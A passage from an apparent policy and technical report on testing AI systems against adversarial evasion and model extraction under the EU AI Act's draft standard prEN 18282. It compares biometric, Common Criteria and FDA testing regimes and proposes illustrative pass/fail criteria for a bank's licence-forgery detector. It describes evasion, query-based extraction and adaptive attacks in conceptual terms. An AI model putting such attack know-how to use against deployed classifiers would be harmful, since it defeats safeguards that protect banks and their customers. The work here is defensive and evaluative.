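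Citation of the standard creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may ignore the standard but must then show compliance in another way. An authority may still challenge a conforming system but must prove that it breaks the law.

The presumption of conformity matters a great deal if a standard lets the provider choose the pass mark. If the cited standard required providers to set a threshold for robust accuracy and meet it, a provider could choose 60% at a budget of 2 brightness levels, score 63%, and gain the presumption. An authority that considered 60% too low would then have to show why, whereas without the presumption the provider would have to show that 60% was enough.

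### What the draft counts as an attack

prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is about 55 pages long and is meant to support Article 15(5). A free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions. DIN, the German standards body, sells its edition, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from €149.80.

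The draft defines adversarial examples and model evasion separately. An adversarial example includes "a small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Model evasion is any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs or classes of inputs, whatever the size of the change. The people who wore masks and wigs to fool ID.me were evading a model, but the changes they made were not small. The clause on defences covers "Adversarial attacks or model evasion", while the corresponding test clause is headed "Adversarial testing". A laboratory could read that heading narrowly and test only small changes, although the Act's wording sets no limit on size.

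The draft defines a confidentiality attack as one that compromises a system's confidentiality, for instance by extracting or inferring sensitive information about its training data, parameters or proprietary behaviour. A note lists model inversion, membership inference and model extraction as examples. This settles the doubt about the Act's wording, at least for anyone who relies on the standard. However, because the category groups three attacks with different metrics, a provider could defend against one and neglect the others.

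The draft treats "model extraction attack" as a synonym of "model theft". Its definition, adapted from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, covers copying a model through queries and through "direct access", such as downloading the weights from a server. The two methods need different tests. A provider might test only whether its servers can be broken into and report that it had tested for model theft, even though anyone with an account could still copy the model through its interface. The definition is also inconsistent with one of the draft's notes, which describes confidentiality attacks as exploiting observable outputs, responses or interfaces. An intruder who downloads the weights may not exploit any of these.

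An attack counts as theft only if the attacker can copy the model, its parameters or "sufficient parts thereof". The definition does not specify how much is sufficient, so reasonable assessors could disagree about whether the final layer of a language model is enough, or whether a substitute detector is enough if it agrees with the bank's only slightly more often than a model trained without queries does.

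### Five kinds of measure

Before choosing any defences, a provider has to determine the system's circumstances, identify its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, and decide which risks are relevant. Clause 10 of the draft then covers the defences. For each main type of attack, it has separate subclauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks, the five actions listed in Article 15(5). The draft defines detection as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, and control as limiting or managing their consequences over time.

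The table gives possible measures for the bank's detector and ways to test them. They are illustrations, not provisions of the draft.

| Measure | Against evasion | Against extraction | What a laboratory could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Train the detector on adversarial examples | Return only labels | Robust accuracy; the copy's gain in fidelity over the baseline |
| Detect | Flag repeated uploads of nearly identical licences | Flag accounts with unusual queries | Detection rate and false alarm rate |
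| Respond | Send flagged licences to a person | Suspend flagged accounts | Time taken, and attacks that succeed meanwhile |
| Resolve | Retrain the detector on forgeries that passed | Remove the interface option that the attacker used | Results of the same attack, and of adapted ones, on the new version |
| Control | Restrict transfers from new accounts | Replace the model regularly, so that copies go out of date | Damage from an attack that succeeds |

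Splitting the measures into five subclauses helps because a supplier cannot satisfy them all just by training a more robust model. It also requires more tests, since robust accuracy covers only prevention and the other four measures need metrics that evasion research seldom reports.

The five measures suit some attacks better than others. Detection and response suit network intrusions, which often leave traces that staff can follow. A successful evasion may look like any other accepted licence. After an extraction, the bank can close the attacker's accounts but cannot take back the copy, so much depends on how early it detects the queries. An assessor who gave all five measures equal weight could therefore pass a detector that has excellent response plans even if nobody would notice the attacks.

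### The testing clauses

The test specification would have to come from Clause 11, "Verification and testing requirements". The table matches the clause's public headings to the seven elements. A dash means no heading names the element, although the text under a heading could still cover it.

| Element | Evasion | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Target | – | – |
| Attacker's goal | 11.5.2, Identification of relevant adversarial attacks | – |
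| Attacker's knowledge | 11.5.4, Attacker knowledge assumptions | – |
| Attacker's budget | – | – |
| Procedure | 11.5.3, Test design and execution | 11.6, Confidentiality testing |
| Metric | – | – |
| Acceptance criterion | 11.9, Acceptance criteria | 11.9, Acceptance criteria |

On this evidence, the draft goes further than the international documents in two respects. It has a subclause on the attacker's knowledge, which the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 leaves out, and a testing clause that should cover extraction. Clause 11.8, on "composite and red-team testing", could also cover an attacker who copies the detector and then uses the copy to prepare forgeries. (In red-team testing, a group of people act as attackers.)

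The contents list also shows that these clauses are short. In the DIN edition, Clause 11 runs from page 36 to page 40. Adversarial testing takes up about a page. Confidentiality testing, which covers extraction, membership inference and model inversion, takes up less than a page, all of it on page 39. The acceptance criteria share page 40 with parts of five other clauses and subclauses, so they can be a few paragraphs long at most.

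A short clause can still be precise if it requires a test method from another document. Standards do this through normative references, which are documents whose content users must apply to conform. The draft has no normative references. Annex A offers guidance and Annex C lists related standards, but both are informative, so providers do not have to follow them. Any mandatory test procedure must therefore be in the draft itself.

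One page of the standard could not specify attack settings for photographs, malware, loan applications and text. It could require the provider to choose the settings, justify them and assume a white-box attacker. That would be useful, but two laboratories could still get different results for the same detector.

### Objective criteria and justified alternatives

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. The introduction is more flexible. Under its Principle 3, a provider may use alternative measures where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", because techniques and tools are not equally mature or available for every type of system. The provider must be able to justify these measures in the technical documentation.

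These two statements may conflict, depending on what the criteria measure. Suppose the bank's supplier bought its model from another company and cannot retrain it on adversarial examples, so it limits uploads and has a person check doubtful licences instead. If the criterion is an outcome, such as the share of forgeries that the whole system accepts under a specified attack, the substitution does no harm, because a laboratory can run the same test to see whether the alternative works. If the criterion is whether the supplier used adversarial training or a justified alternative, the result depends on how persuasive the justification is.

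Outcome criteria can also be weaker than they appear if suppliers set their own goals. The scope provides for objectivity only in judging whether a solution achieves "a given vulnerability-related goal", and it does not specify who sets that goal.

Some flexibility is reasonable because verifiers cannot yet handle many commercial networks and researchers have not agreed on a benchmark for extraction. Requiring a proof of robustness for every model would exclude useful products or encourage meaningless paperwork. But Principle 3 refers to "techniques, tools, and practices", which could include testing methods as well as defences. A supplier could then claim that an adaptive attack was not reasonably attainable and submit an FGSM result with a justification instead.

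The drafting rules for standards do not allow requirements in introductions, so Principle 3's effect will depend partly on whether the numbered clauses repeat it. The committee could remove most of the risk by allowing alternative defences but not alternative acceptance criteria.

### Is the law too vague?

Legal and technical researchers have criticised both the Act and the planned standards. Nolte and colleagues find legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose AI models. They conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. This requirement fits evasion better than extraction, because an attacker can extract a model without disrupting its performance.

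Their distinction between systems and models also affects how to read paragraph 5, which requires high-risk AI *systems* to be resilient but describes evasion as causing the AI *model* to make a mistake. Suppose a forged licence fools the bank's classifier, but a later check against the licensing authority's records catches it. The attack has succeeded against the model but not against the system. Article 15 does not make clear whether the provider must also protect the model.

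*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on context. An assessor has to know which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it will operate. The choice of tests and metrics also depends on the use case, the data and the model. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission recognises that providers need at least a range of technical options to choose from. According to the paper, the planned standards cover all sectors at once and do not yet offer that detail. The paper proposes a layered framework that would take account of context.

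One can defend the Act by pointing out that changing a number written into law would require new legislation, whereas a committee can revise a standard. The JRC's description of the role of standards supports this division of work between law and standards. *Lost in Vagueness* does not really dispute it, but objects that the standards lack the detail too, so each provider has to supply it.

Because of the presumption of conformity, vagueness in the standard is a more serious problem than vagueness in the Act.

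Published compliance aids can easily turn general duties into questions about paperwork. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes/no check on whether the provider has completed and recorded reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if its report showed 40% accuracy.

### A separate standard for robustness

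The draft standard prEN 18282 deals only with AI-specific cybersecurity, and users are supposed to combine it with other harmonised standards. Accidents under Article 15(4) belong in the prEN 18229 series on trustworthiness, which another working group of JTC 21 is writing.

JTC 21 reorganised that series in 2026. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, listed logging, transparency and human oversight under Part 1, and accuracy and robustness under Part 2. The portal's July sheet, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), lists three parts, one each for logging, transparency and human oversight. Work on a new Part 5 for robustness began on 4 August, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN's project page for a separate Part 4, on accuracy, gives the same start date.

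The change has left some confusing references. DIN's page for Part 2 still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency, while StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* uses the new title, "Transparency". AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has issued a non-binding robustness guide to help providers until harmonised standards are ready. The guide highlights Part 2, under its old title, as a key reference, so a provider who looks there for robustness tests could find a standard on transparency instead.

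Separating accidents from attacks makes sense because they need different tests, but some inputs can be either. Glare on a licence photograph, for example, may be accidental, or a forger may have produced it deliberately. A robustness test would sample the glare that ordinary customers produce, while an evasion test would search for the angle most likely to fool the detector. If each working group assumes that the other has covered glare, a laboratory could follow both standards without ever searching for that angle.

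Separate standards could also let a provider pass each test with a different version of its product. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, so a provider could submit one version tuned for accuracy under Part 4 and another tuned to resist attacks under prEN 18282. To prevent this, the standards would have to require a single release to pass all the tests with the same settings.

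### The Cyber Resilience Act

Many high-risk AI systems will also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for hardware and software with digital connections. Under Article 12 of that act, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, and if the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

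The last condition prevents manufacturers from using the link to avoid attack tests. A manufacturer could encrypt its connections, issue updates promptly and fix every known software fault, and still have a model that accepts altered licences. It would still have to demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, and Article 12 gives no method for doing so.

The draft of prEN 18282 also takes its concept of cybersecurity risk from the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines it as a combination of the size of a loss or disruption and the probability of the incident. An attack test measures only part of this risk. Suppose forgers submit 2,000 altered licences a year, 10% get through, and each of those costs the bank €5,000. The annual loss is €1 million. The test can estimate the 10%, but the bank has to find the other two figures elsewhere. If forgers submitted only 20 altered licences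 a year, the loss would be €10,000, even though the model's robust accuracy would be the same.

This may be a reason to vary the acceptance criterion between products, but it is a poor reason to leave out the measurement, because a provider cannot calculate the risk without knowing how often attacks succeed. Estimates of how often people will attack can also go out of date quickly once somebody publishes a working method.

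Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also in preparation. *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* is a draft on general principles. The headings in its contents list cover how a manufacturer should manage risk, including security by design, product context and criteria for accepting risk. They do not mention particular attacks on AI models.

### The enquiry and the postponed dates

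The proposal to write prEN 18282, available from the British standards body BSI, drew on a May 2022 draft of the Commission's request and the March 2024 text of the AI Act. A catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft lists the enquiry as due in August 2025. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, lists 6 July as the close of voting. DIN accepted comments until 15 July.

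None of these entries gives the result of the vote. In July, Portail Qualité still listed prEN 18282 as under development, though EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, had already been published. Publication of prEN 18282 is planned for 12 January 2027. Even then, it would not give a presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. After consultations in 2025 revealed problems with implementation, the European Commission proposed amendments. These entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If CEN and CENELEC publish on schedule, providers of systems for the listed uses will have less than 11 months to apply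 the standard, and citation could take up some of that time.

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their own procedure. Normally, a draft goes through an enquiry, the committee revises it, and members hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can now be published without the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. The two organisations call this an exceptional and temporary response to urgent demand, and emphasise that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that people can comment even if they do not belong to their national standards body.

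Several members of the technical committee objected, warning that the change could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to CMS, a law firm. The change matters for attack tests mainly because CEN and CENELEC leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard when they skip the formal vote. ETUC's newsletter describes strict time limits for resolving comments, so the committee may still manage some corrections before publication. But if prEN 18282 takes the shortened route, a laboratory that used the enquiry to ask for a fixed perturbation budget may have to wait for the second edition.

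## Tests that already set attack-specific criteria

Laboratories already put other products through pass/fail tests against deliberate attacks. Certifiers of face and fingerprint readers limit how often fakes may succeed, and evaluators of smart cards and similar products rate attacks by how hard they are to carry out. A standard for AI models could borrow from both, though some of the rules would fit badly.

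### Fake faces and fingerprints

In a presentation attack, someone shows a fake to a biometric sensor, such as a mask to a camera or a gelatine print to a fingerprint reader. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), usually cited as ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers how to test whether a product notices. It calls all the fakes made by one recipe a "species", even if they copy different people, and defines two error rates:

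- the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one species that the detector takes for genuine;
- the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it takes for attacks.

If a laboratory presents one species *N* times and the detector recognises *D* of the attempts as attacks, then APCER = 1 − *D*/*N*. The laboratory calculates this separately for each species. Suppose three species are tested in 100 attempts each and succeed 1, 2 and 12 times. The average rate is 5%, but an attacker who finds the most successful species will keep using it, so the worst rate, 12%, is a better guide to the risk.

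The standard gives a more extreme example with ten species. One system detects every attack that uses nine of the species and none that use the tenth, for an average detection rate of 90%. Another detects 85% of attacks with each species. The first has the higher average, but anyone who learns how to make the tenth species can defeat it every time.

A detector could also stop every attack by rejecting nearly everyone. According to ISO/IEC's *Informační technologie* (2024), the Czech edition of the standard, a report does not conform if it merges APCER and BPCER into one figure. In one of its examples, a complete system accepts no attacks but rejects 65% of genuine users. With a looser threshold, it rejects only 1% of genuine users but accepts 41% of attacks.

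### The limits that certifiers apply

ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not set a pass mark, so certification programmes add their own. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, certifies biometric components for devices and face checks for remote identity verification. The table gives the main limits in the Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which *Face Verification Resource Documentation*, also from the Alliance, lists as the active version for face checks.

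| Certification | Attacks accepted, per species | Attacks accepted, all species | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device component, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | – | 7% (level 1), 5% (level 1+) |
| Device component, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | – | 7% (level 2), 5% (level 2+) |
| Remote face check | 7% | 4% | 7%, or 5% at level 2 if the product reads the photo electronically from the document |

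These rates apply to the complete system, so a fake counts as a success only if it passes the detector and also matches the person it copies. The laboratory chooses 14 species, makes one fake of each species for each of 15 people, and presents every fake ten times. Of the resulting 150 attempts per species, at most ten may succeed under the 7% limit and at most 22 under the 15% limit.

The system with a worst rate of 12% would pass under a 15% limit and fail under a 7% limit, although its average of 5% is below both. Remote face checks also have a 4% limit on the overall rate, which can fail a product that stays under 7% for every species. For example, a product that accepts nine of 150 attempts with each species has an overall rate of 6%, so it fails.

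FIDO's limits are precise, but a pass is weaker evidence than it looks. If a fake's true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, it still has about an 11% chance of succeeding no more than ten times in 150. FIDO allows for chance when it measures how often a product rejects genuine users, by applying the limit to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, but it uses the raw count for fakes.

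An attacker may also get several tries. FIDO requires remote face checks to stop after five, but recommends switching the limit off during the test. A fake that succeeds 7% of the time on each try would get through at least once in five independent tries about 30% of the time. The bank would need the 30% figure to estimate its losses.

At level 2 for device components, FIDO's standard gives two different limits for the share of people a product may accept when they try their own face or finger on someone else's account. The table allows 1%, but the text allows only 0.01%, so a laboratory could pass or fail the same product depending on which limit it used.

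Other tests limit the attacker's spending. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022*, by the US test laboratory iBeta, describes a test that allows up to $300 of material per species (a type of attack instrument, such as a mask) and lets 1% of attacks succeed. A spending limit suits masks better than evasion attacks, since a person with free software and an ordinary computer can already run most of the standard evasion attacks.

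### Recipes and computed attacks

A laboratory can make gelatine fingerprints from a written recipe and use them on every product it tests, and FIDO's administrators check that the fakes are roughly equivalent across laboratories. But an attacker computes an adversarial example for a particular model. A picture that fools one licence detector may not fool another, or the next release of the same detector, so a catalogue of pictures would soon lose its value.

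A standard could instead list the attack programs, with their versions and settings. Each program would correspond to a species, and the laboratory would run it again for each model. This would work reasonably well for AutoAttack but not for an adaptive attack, which a specialist has to design after studying the defence.

The difference from biometrics is one of degree. ISO/IEC 30107-3 states that a tester could easily define tens of thousands of fingerprint species from current materials by varying properties such as the mixture, thickness and moisture. It adds that error rates for one set of fakes may not apply to another, and that a different laboratory may not be able to reproduce them. To address this, FIDO requires the laboratory to tailor four of the 14 species to the product's technology. A test for evasion could also combine a fixed list of attacks with attacks designed for the product.

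FIDO also requires the laboratory to give the vendor its recipes well before the test. This would be risky for an evasion test, because developers can tune a model to known attacks. The laboratory could instead disclose the attacker's budget and goal in advance and withhold the adaptive attack.

The worst-species rule also needs changing. It assumes that an attacker uses the same recipe every time, but someone with a copy of the detector can try every attack on each licence in private and submit the version that works. An evasion test should therefore combine the results for each input, counting a success if any attack works, as AutoAttack does.

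Biometric tests offer little guidance on injection attacks, the kind that most resembles digital evasion. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds an image or video straight into the system. FIDO requires the vendor to document its protections against this and the laboratory to verify the documentation, but it does not require the laboratory to attempt an injection. If a bank accepts uploaded pictures, attackers can submit digital images directly, so a test based only on objects held up to a camera would miss much of what they can do.

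The two error rates suit a detector of extraction queries, and a laboratory could report the accounts the detector misses separately for each extraction method. The rates do not work for the extraction itself, because an attack uses thousands of answers to produce one copy, whose quality can vary. A fake face, by contrast, is either accepted or rejected, and a laboratory can test it 150 times in an afternoon.

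The most useful rule for both extraction and evasion tests may be the ISO/IEC 30107-3 requirement that a report state how much the evaluator knew about the product's defences and which configuration they tested.

### Rating the effort behind an attack

The Common Criteria are international standards for evaluating the security of IT products, and ISO/IEC 18045 is the method evaluators follow. The method includes a way to rate "attack potential", the effort and resources an attack requires. The evaluator gives points for the time the attack takes and for the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment, and a higher total means a harder attack.

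The table shows ratings for two attacks on the bank's detector, using the points in version 3.1, revision 5 of the method. In the evasion attack, an attacker with published code alters a forged licence by trial and error. In the extraction attack, an attacker spreads 50,000 queries over many accounts and trains a substitute model.

| Factor | Evasion attack | Points | Extraction attack | Points |
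|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week | 1 | Up to a month | 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access | Easy | 1 | Moderately difficult | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | | 14 |

A total of up to 9 counts as "basic", 10 to 13 as "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 as "moderate" and 20 to 24 as "high". The evasion attack counts as basic and the extraction attack as moderate.

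Certification ties these bands to levels of vulnerability analysis. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets up the EU's Common Criteria scheme, accepts levels 1 and 2 for a "substantial" certificate and levels 3 to 5 for a "high" one. At level 3, a product has to resist attacks up to enhanced-basic. The extraction attack scores 14, one point above that band, so it would not stop the detector from getting a certificate. If another evaluator decided that the attacker need only be proficient, the score would drop to 11 and the detector would fail.

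Ratings also go out of date. If someone publishes a tool that lets a proficient attacker finish the extraction in a week, the total drops from 14 to 8 even though the detector hasn't changed. This is a reason to rate attacks again at each evaluation, and the updated points may reflect difficulty more accurately than a fixed list of "difficult" attacks.

The rating has no factor for the number of queries, so two extractions that each take a month could get the same score even if one needed a thousand times as many queries. A total score also doesn't show how the effort is spread. A European research project called BEAT developed a version for biometrics that separates the effort of preparing an attack from the effort of carrying it out. That distinction is useful for rating an attack in which someone copies the detector and then uses the copy to prepare forgeries, because building the copy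 is slow but each extra forgery then takes very little effort.

The Common Criteria rule for failing a product transfers badly to evasion. Under that rule, one attack that succeeds repeatedly is normally enough to fail the product, if the attack is within the level of effort being considered. ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes such an attack, a "golden fake", which repeatedly defeats a product that did well against a standard set of fakes. Most classifiers always give the same answer to the same input, so an adversarial example that works once will work every time. Even the best models on RobustBench still make errors under attack, so they would all fail under this rule.

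That may be the right result for a door lock, where one reliable fake is enough to get in. It is harder to justify for a licence detector that is one of several checks. For such a product, a standard could use attack potential to set which attacks the laboratory must try, and a success rate to determine the result.

Until the end of 2027, European certifiers may use the version that these points come from. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2026), the fourth edition of ISO/IEC 18045, came out in May, so a new AI standard would have to specify which edition's points it uses.

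### Limiting the tester's time

EN 17640, a European method for evaluating IT products, fixes the time and workload in advance, whereas a Common Criteria evaluation can run far longer than planned. SIST's *Fixed time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2021), the Slovenian edition of the public draft, divides the work into 12 tasks, including vulnerability testing and penetration testing. Whoever sets up a certification scheme chooses the tasks and decides, for example, how many days an evaluator spends on each.

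If every laboratory had to spend ten days attacking a detector, a supplier could not get an easier pass by choosing a laboratory that stops after an afternoon. A fixed duration would also let small companies estimate the cost of a test and give laboratories time for adaptive attacks that no checklist could describe.

But when computers carry out most of an attack, the effort possible in a fixed time depends on the hardware. In five days, a laboratory with one graphics processor has 120 processor-hours for running attacks, and a laboratory with 100 has 12,000. The second can run 100 times as many restarts or train 100 times as many substitute models. A fixed-time test of a model would therefore also need a limit on computation, perhaps counted in passes through the model, as in AttackBench.

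Extraction has the opposite problem, because the service can slow the attacker down. Suppose the bank allows 1,000 queries a day. A five-day test collects 5,000 answers, while a patient attacker could collect 50,000 in 50 days. To test the longer attack, the laboratory could switch off the daily limit and allow itself 50,000 queries from the start, much as FIDO recommends for its limit on tries, then test the daily limit separately.

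EN 17640 also cannot be used on its own, because the draft requires each scheme to supply security requirements for its own type of product. An annex suggests acceptance criteria under headings such as access control, secure boot, cryptography and updates, but none of the headings concerns machine learning. The method can set how long an evaluator looks for weaknesses in a model, but a scheme would still have to define what counts as a weakness.

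### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead has a reviewer judge evidence that the manufacturer presents. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists model evasion, "model inversion/stealing" and data poisoning among the threats to such devices. The draft is not binding, and manufacturers preparing a submission may want to check whether the FDA has since issued a final version.

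Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how their security testing addresses the risks to the model. It mentions penetration testing and fuzz testing, in which a tester feeds software malformed inputs. Fuzz testing finds crashes and mishandled files, but it is a poor substitute for an evasion attack because an adversarial example is usually a valid image. The FDA's 2023 general guidance on device cybersecurity adds that a penetration test report should describe the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration, methods and results.

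Neither document sets a perturbation budget, a query budget or a pass mark for these attacks. If a manufacturer reports that its X-ray classifier has a robust accuracy of 70%, a reviewer can ask why the manufacturer chose its perturbation budget, whether the attack was adaptive and what happens to a patient when the classifier is wrong. This flexibility is useful because the devices differ so much. But it depends on the reviewer knowing which questions to ask, and two manufacturers could submit results that aren't comparable.

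The same test report contents could easily be used for other products, but a system in which suppliers assess themselves would lose the reviewer's judgement, because nobody would ask the follow-up questions. A safety regulator may also give extraction less attention than evasion, because copying an X-ray classifier does not directly hurt a patient. A manufacturer could still have to consider extraction if the copy helps someone craft misleading images, or if the attack also reveals patients' data.

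## Deciding pass or fail in an attack test

A laboratory that has to return a pass or a fail needs the perturbation budget set in writing before it starts testing, whereas an FDA reviewer can ask a manufacturer why it chose a particular budget. The two requirements below show how a standard could specify all seven elements for the bank's licence detector. They are illustrations with invented figures, and no standards body has proposed them.

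### An illustrative requirement for evasion

| Element | Evasion requirement (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Target | The release on sale, with its pre-processing, decision threshold and number format unchanged throughout |
| Attacker's goal | A forged licence that the detector labels genuine |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box, including every defence |
| Attacker's budget | Computed attacks: ε = 8 brightness levels on any colour value. Simple edits: any change that leaves the licence readable |
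| Procedure | 1,000 forged licences that the supplier has never seen; four mandatory attacks from named code with fixed settings; five simple edits; at least five working days of adaptive attack |
| Metric | Forged licences that get through, counted once if any computed attack succeeds, and separately if any simple edit succeeds; unaltered genuine licences that the detector rejects |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 84 of 1,000 for computed attacks, at most 38 of 1,000 for simple edits, and at most 47 of 2,000 genuine licences rejected |

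The target includes the number format because developers often change a network's arithmetic to suit particular hardware. ISO/IEC warn in the draft of 24029-3 that this can affect robustness. The same release must also undergo the extraction test because Sharma and colleagues found that adversarial training conflicted with both watermarking and fingerprinting, though only on one small CIFAR-10 network.

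The mandatory attacks are adapted from AutoAttack, whose DLR loss needs at least three labels. The difference between the two raw scores replaces that loss and also avoids the vanishing gradients that large scores can cause. The four attacks are Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with the score difference, FAB and Square Attack.

The simple edits are cropping, blurring, tilting, adding glare and photographing a screen. They represent attacks by forgers who don't compute gradients. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* lists rotation and translation among the attacks that require no knowledge of the model.

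### How much adaptive effort to require

Fixed attacks give a useful baseline, but they can make a defence look much stronger than it is. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) tested a defence that distorts a model's scores to mislead attackers who search by trial and error. Under an ordinary attack with 100 queries, the defended model kept an accuracy of 81.36%. An attacker who knew about the distortion and searched in the opposite direction reduced this to 57.31%. With a smoother distortion, the model kept an accuracy of 76.41% against the same attacker.

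That last figure is inconclusive because the attacker had prepared for the old version of the defence. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an evaluator testing a modified defence has to design the adaptive attack around the modification.

In the illustration, the amount of testing effort therefore depends on the product. The laboratory spends five working days on adaptive attacks, plus five more for every added defence that changes inputs, hides scores or introduces randomness. It may use up to 10,000 passes through the model per licence, so a laboratory with more hardware does not run a harder test. The numbers are debatable, but a supplier who adds three defences should expect a longer test than one who adds none.

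A time limit does not show whether the testers used the time well, but comparing attack results can help. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores the defence, and similar results are a red flag. If the adaptive attack gets no more licences through than the mandatory attacks did, the laboratory has to explain why in its report. The product should not fail automatically, since a detector without added defences may give the attack little to adapt to.

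### Deriving limits and budgets from harm

A limit on successful attacks can follow from the loss that the bank is willing to bear. If *T* is the tolerable loss per year, *N* the expected number of forgers and *H* the harm from each accepted forgery, then the largest acceptable success rate is

*p* = *T* / (*N* × *H*)

Suppose each accepted forgery costs €5,000 and the bank will tolerate losing €100,000 a year to each group of forgers. It expects 200 forgers who compute their alterations and 400 who make simple edits by hand. The formula gives a limit of 10% for computed attacks and a stricter limit of 5% for simple edits, because more people can make them.

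*N* is the least reliable number in the formula. If someone publishes a tool that raises the number of computed forgeries to 800, the limit drops to 2.5%, even though the detector has not changed.

The perturbation budget depends on how large a change can get before it makes the attack more likely to fail. Suppose bank staff glance at every accepted licence before they post a card. In a trial, they notice the alteration in 3% of pictures at 8 brightness levels and in 60% at 16. A forger who goes far beyond 8 levels will lose most of the accounts, so 8 is a reasonable budget. If nobody looks at accepted licences, the false details only have to stay readable, and the budget should be much larger.

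The choice can easily decide the result. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network at several budgets:

| Budget (brightness levels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 92.08 | 86.44 | 80.44 | 66.69 | 43.45 |

With a pass mark of 65%, this network passes at 4 levels and fails at 8. Scoring the area under the whole curve would avoid having to choose a level, but *Evaluating the Evaluators* points out that the area also depends on accuracy before the attack, so it does not allow a fair comparison between models that start with different accuracies.

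A limit derived from harm may also be too strict for any existing product to meet. No model on RobustBench's main list comes near 90% at 8 levels, though a licence detector performs a different task and could do better or worse. A committee would have to try the test on existing products before publishing it. If none passed, banks should not rely on the picture alone. The supplier could then add a check against the licensing authority's records and have the laboratory test the whole system.

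### What a sample can support

Suppose 300 forged licences, all edited in the same way, fail to get past the detector. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of no successes in 300 independent attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

As a general rule, if none of *n* attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For example, if there were no complications in 50 operations, the upper limit on the true rate is about 6%.

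Winkler, Smith and Fryback state in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the rule requires independent trials. If a detector always gives the same answer for the same picture, submitting one picture 300 times counts as a single trial. Making ten similar edits to each of 30 forgeries is not much better, because edits to the same forgery tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the laboratory has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is about 10%.

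A good product can also fail a test that allows no successful attacks. Passing any of the three tests in the table supports the same claim, with 95% confidence, that the attack success rate is below 1%. The table also shows how often a detector with a true rate of 0.1% would pass each test.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance that the good detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% |
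| 913 | 4 | over 99% |

The larger test costs more, but it gives buyers the same assurance and rarely fails a good detector by bad luck.

The acceptance numbers in the evasion requirement come from the same reasoning. If computed attacks had a true success rate of 10%, the chance of 84 or fewer successes in 1,000 would be just under 5%. The simpler rule of "at most 100 in 1,000" would pass a detector with a true rate of 11% about one time in six. The stricter count shifts more of the risk of a wrong result to the supplier. A detector with a true rate of 9% meets the 10% limit but would fail nearly three times in four, so a supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a rate of about 7%.

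The 95% confidence applies only to further attempts of the same kind on similar licences. It doesn't cover a forger who studies the 300 failures and then changes method. For example, the detector that adds up 10,000 pixels could pass a billion noisy trials and still fail the first deliberate attack. Running more attempts reduces sampling error, but reducing the error from weak attacks requires better attacks.

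### An illustrative requirement for extraction

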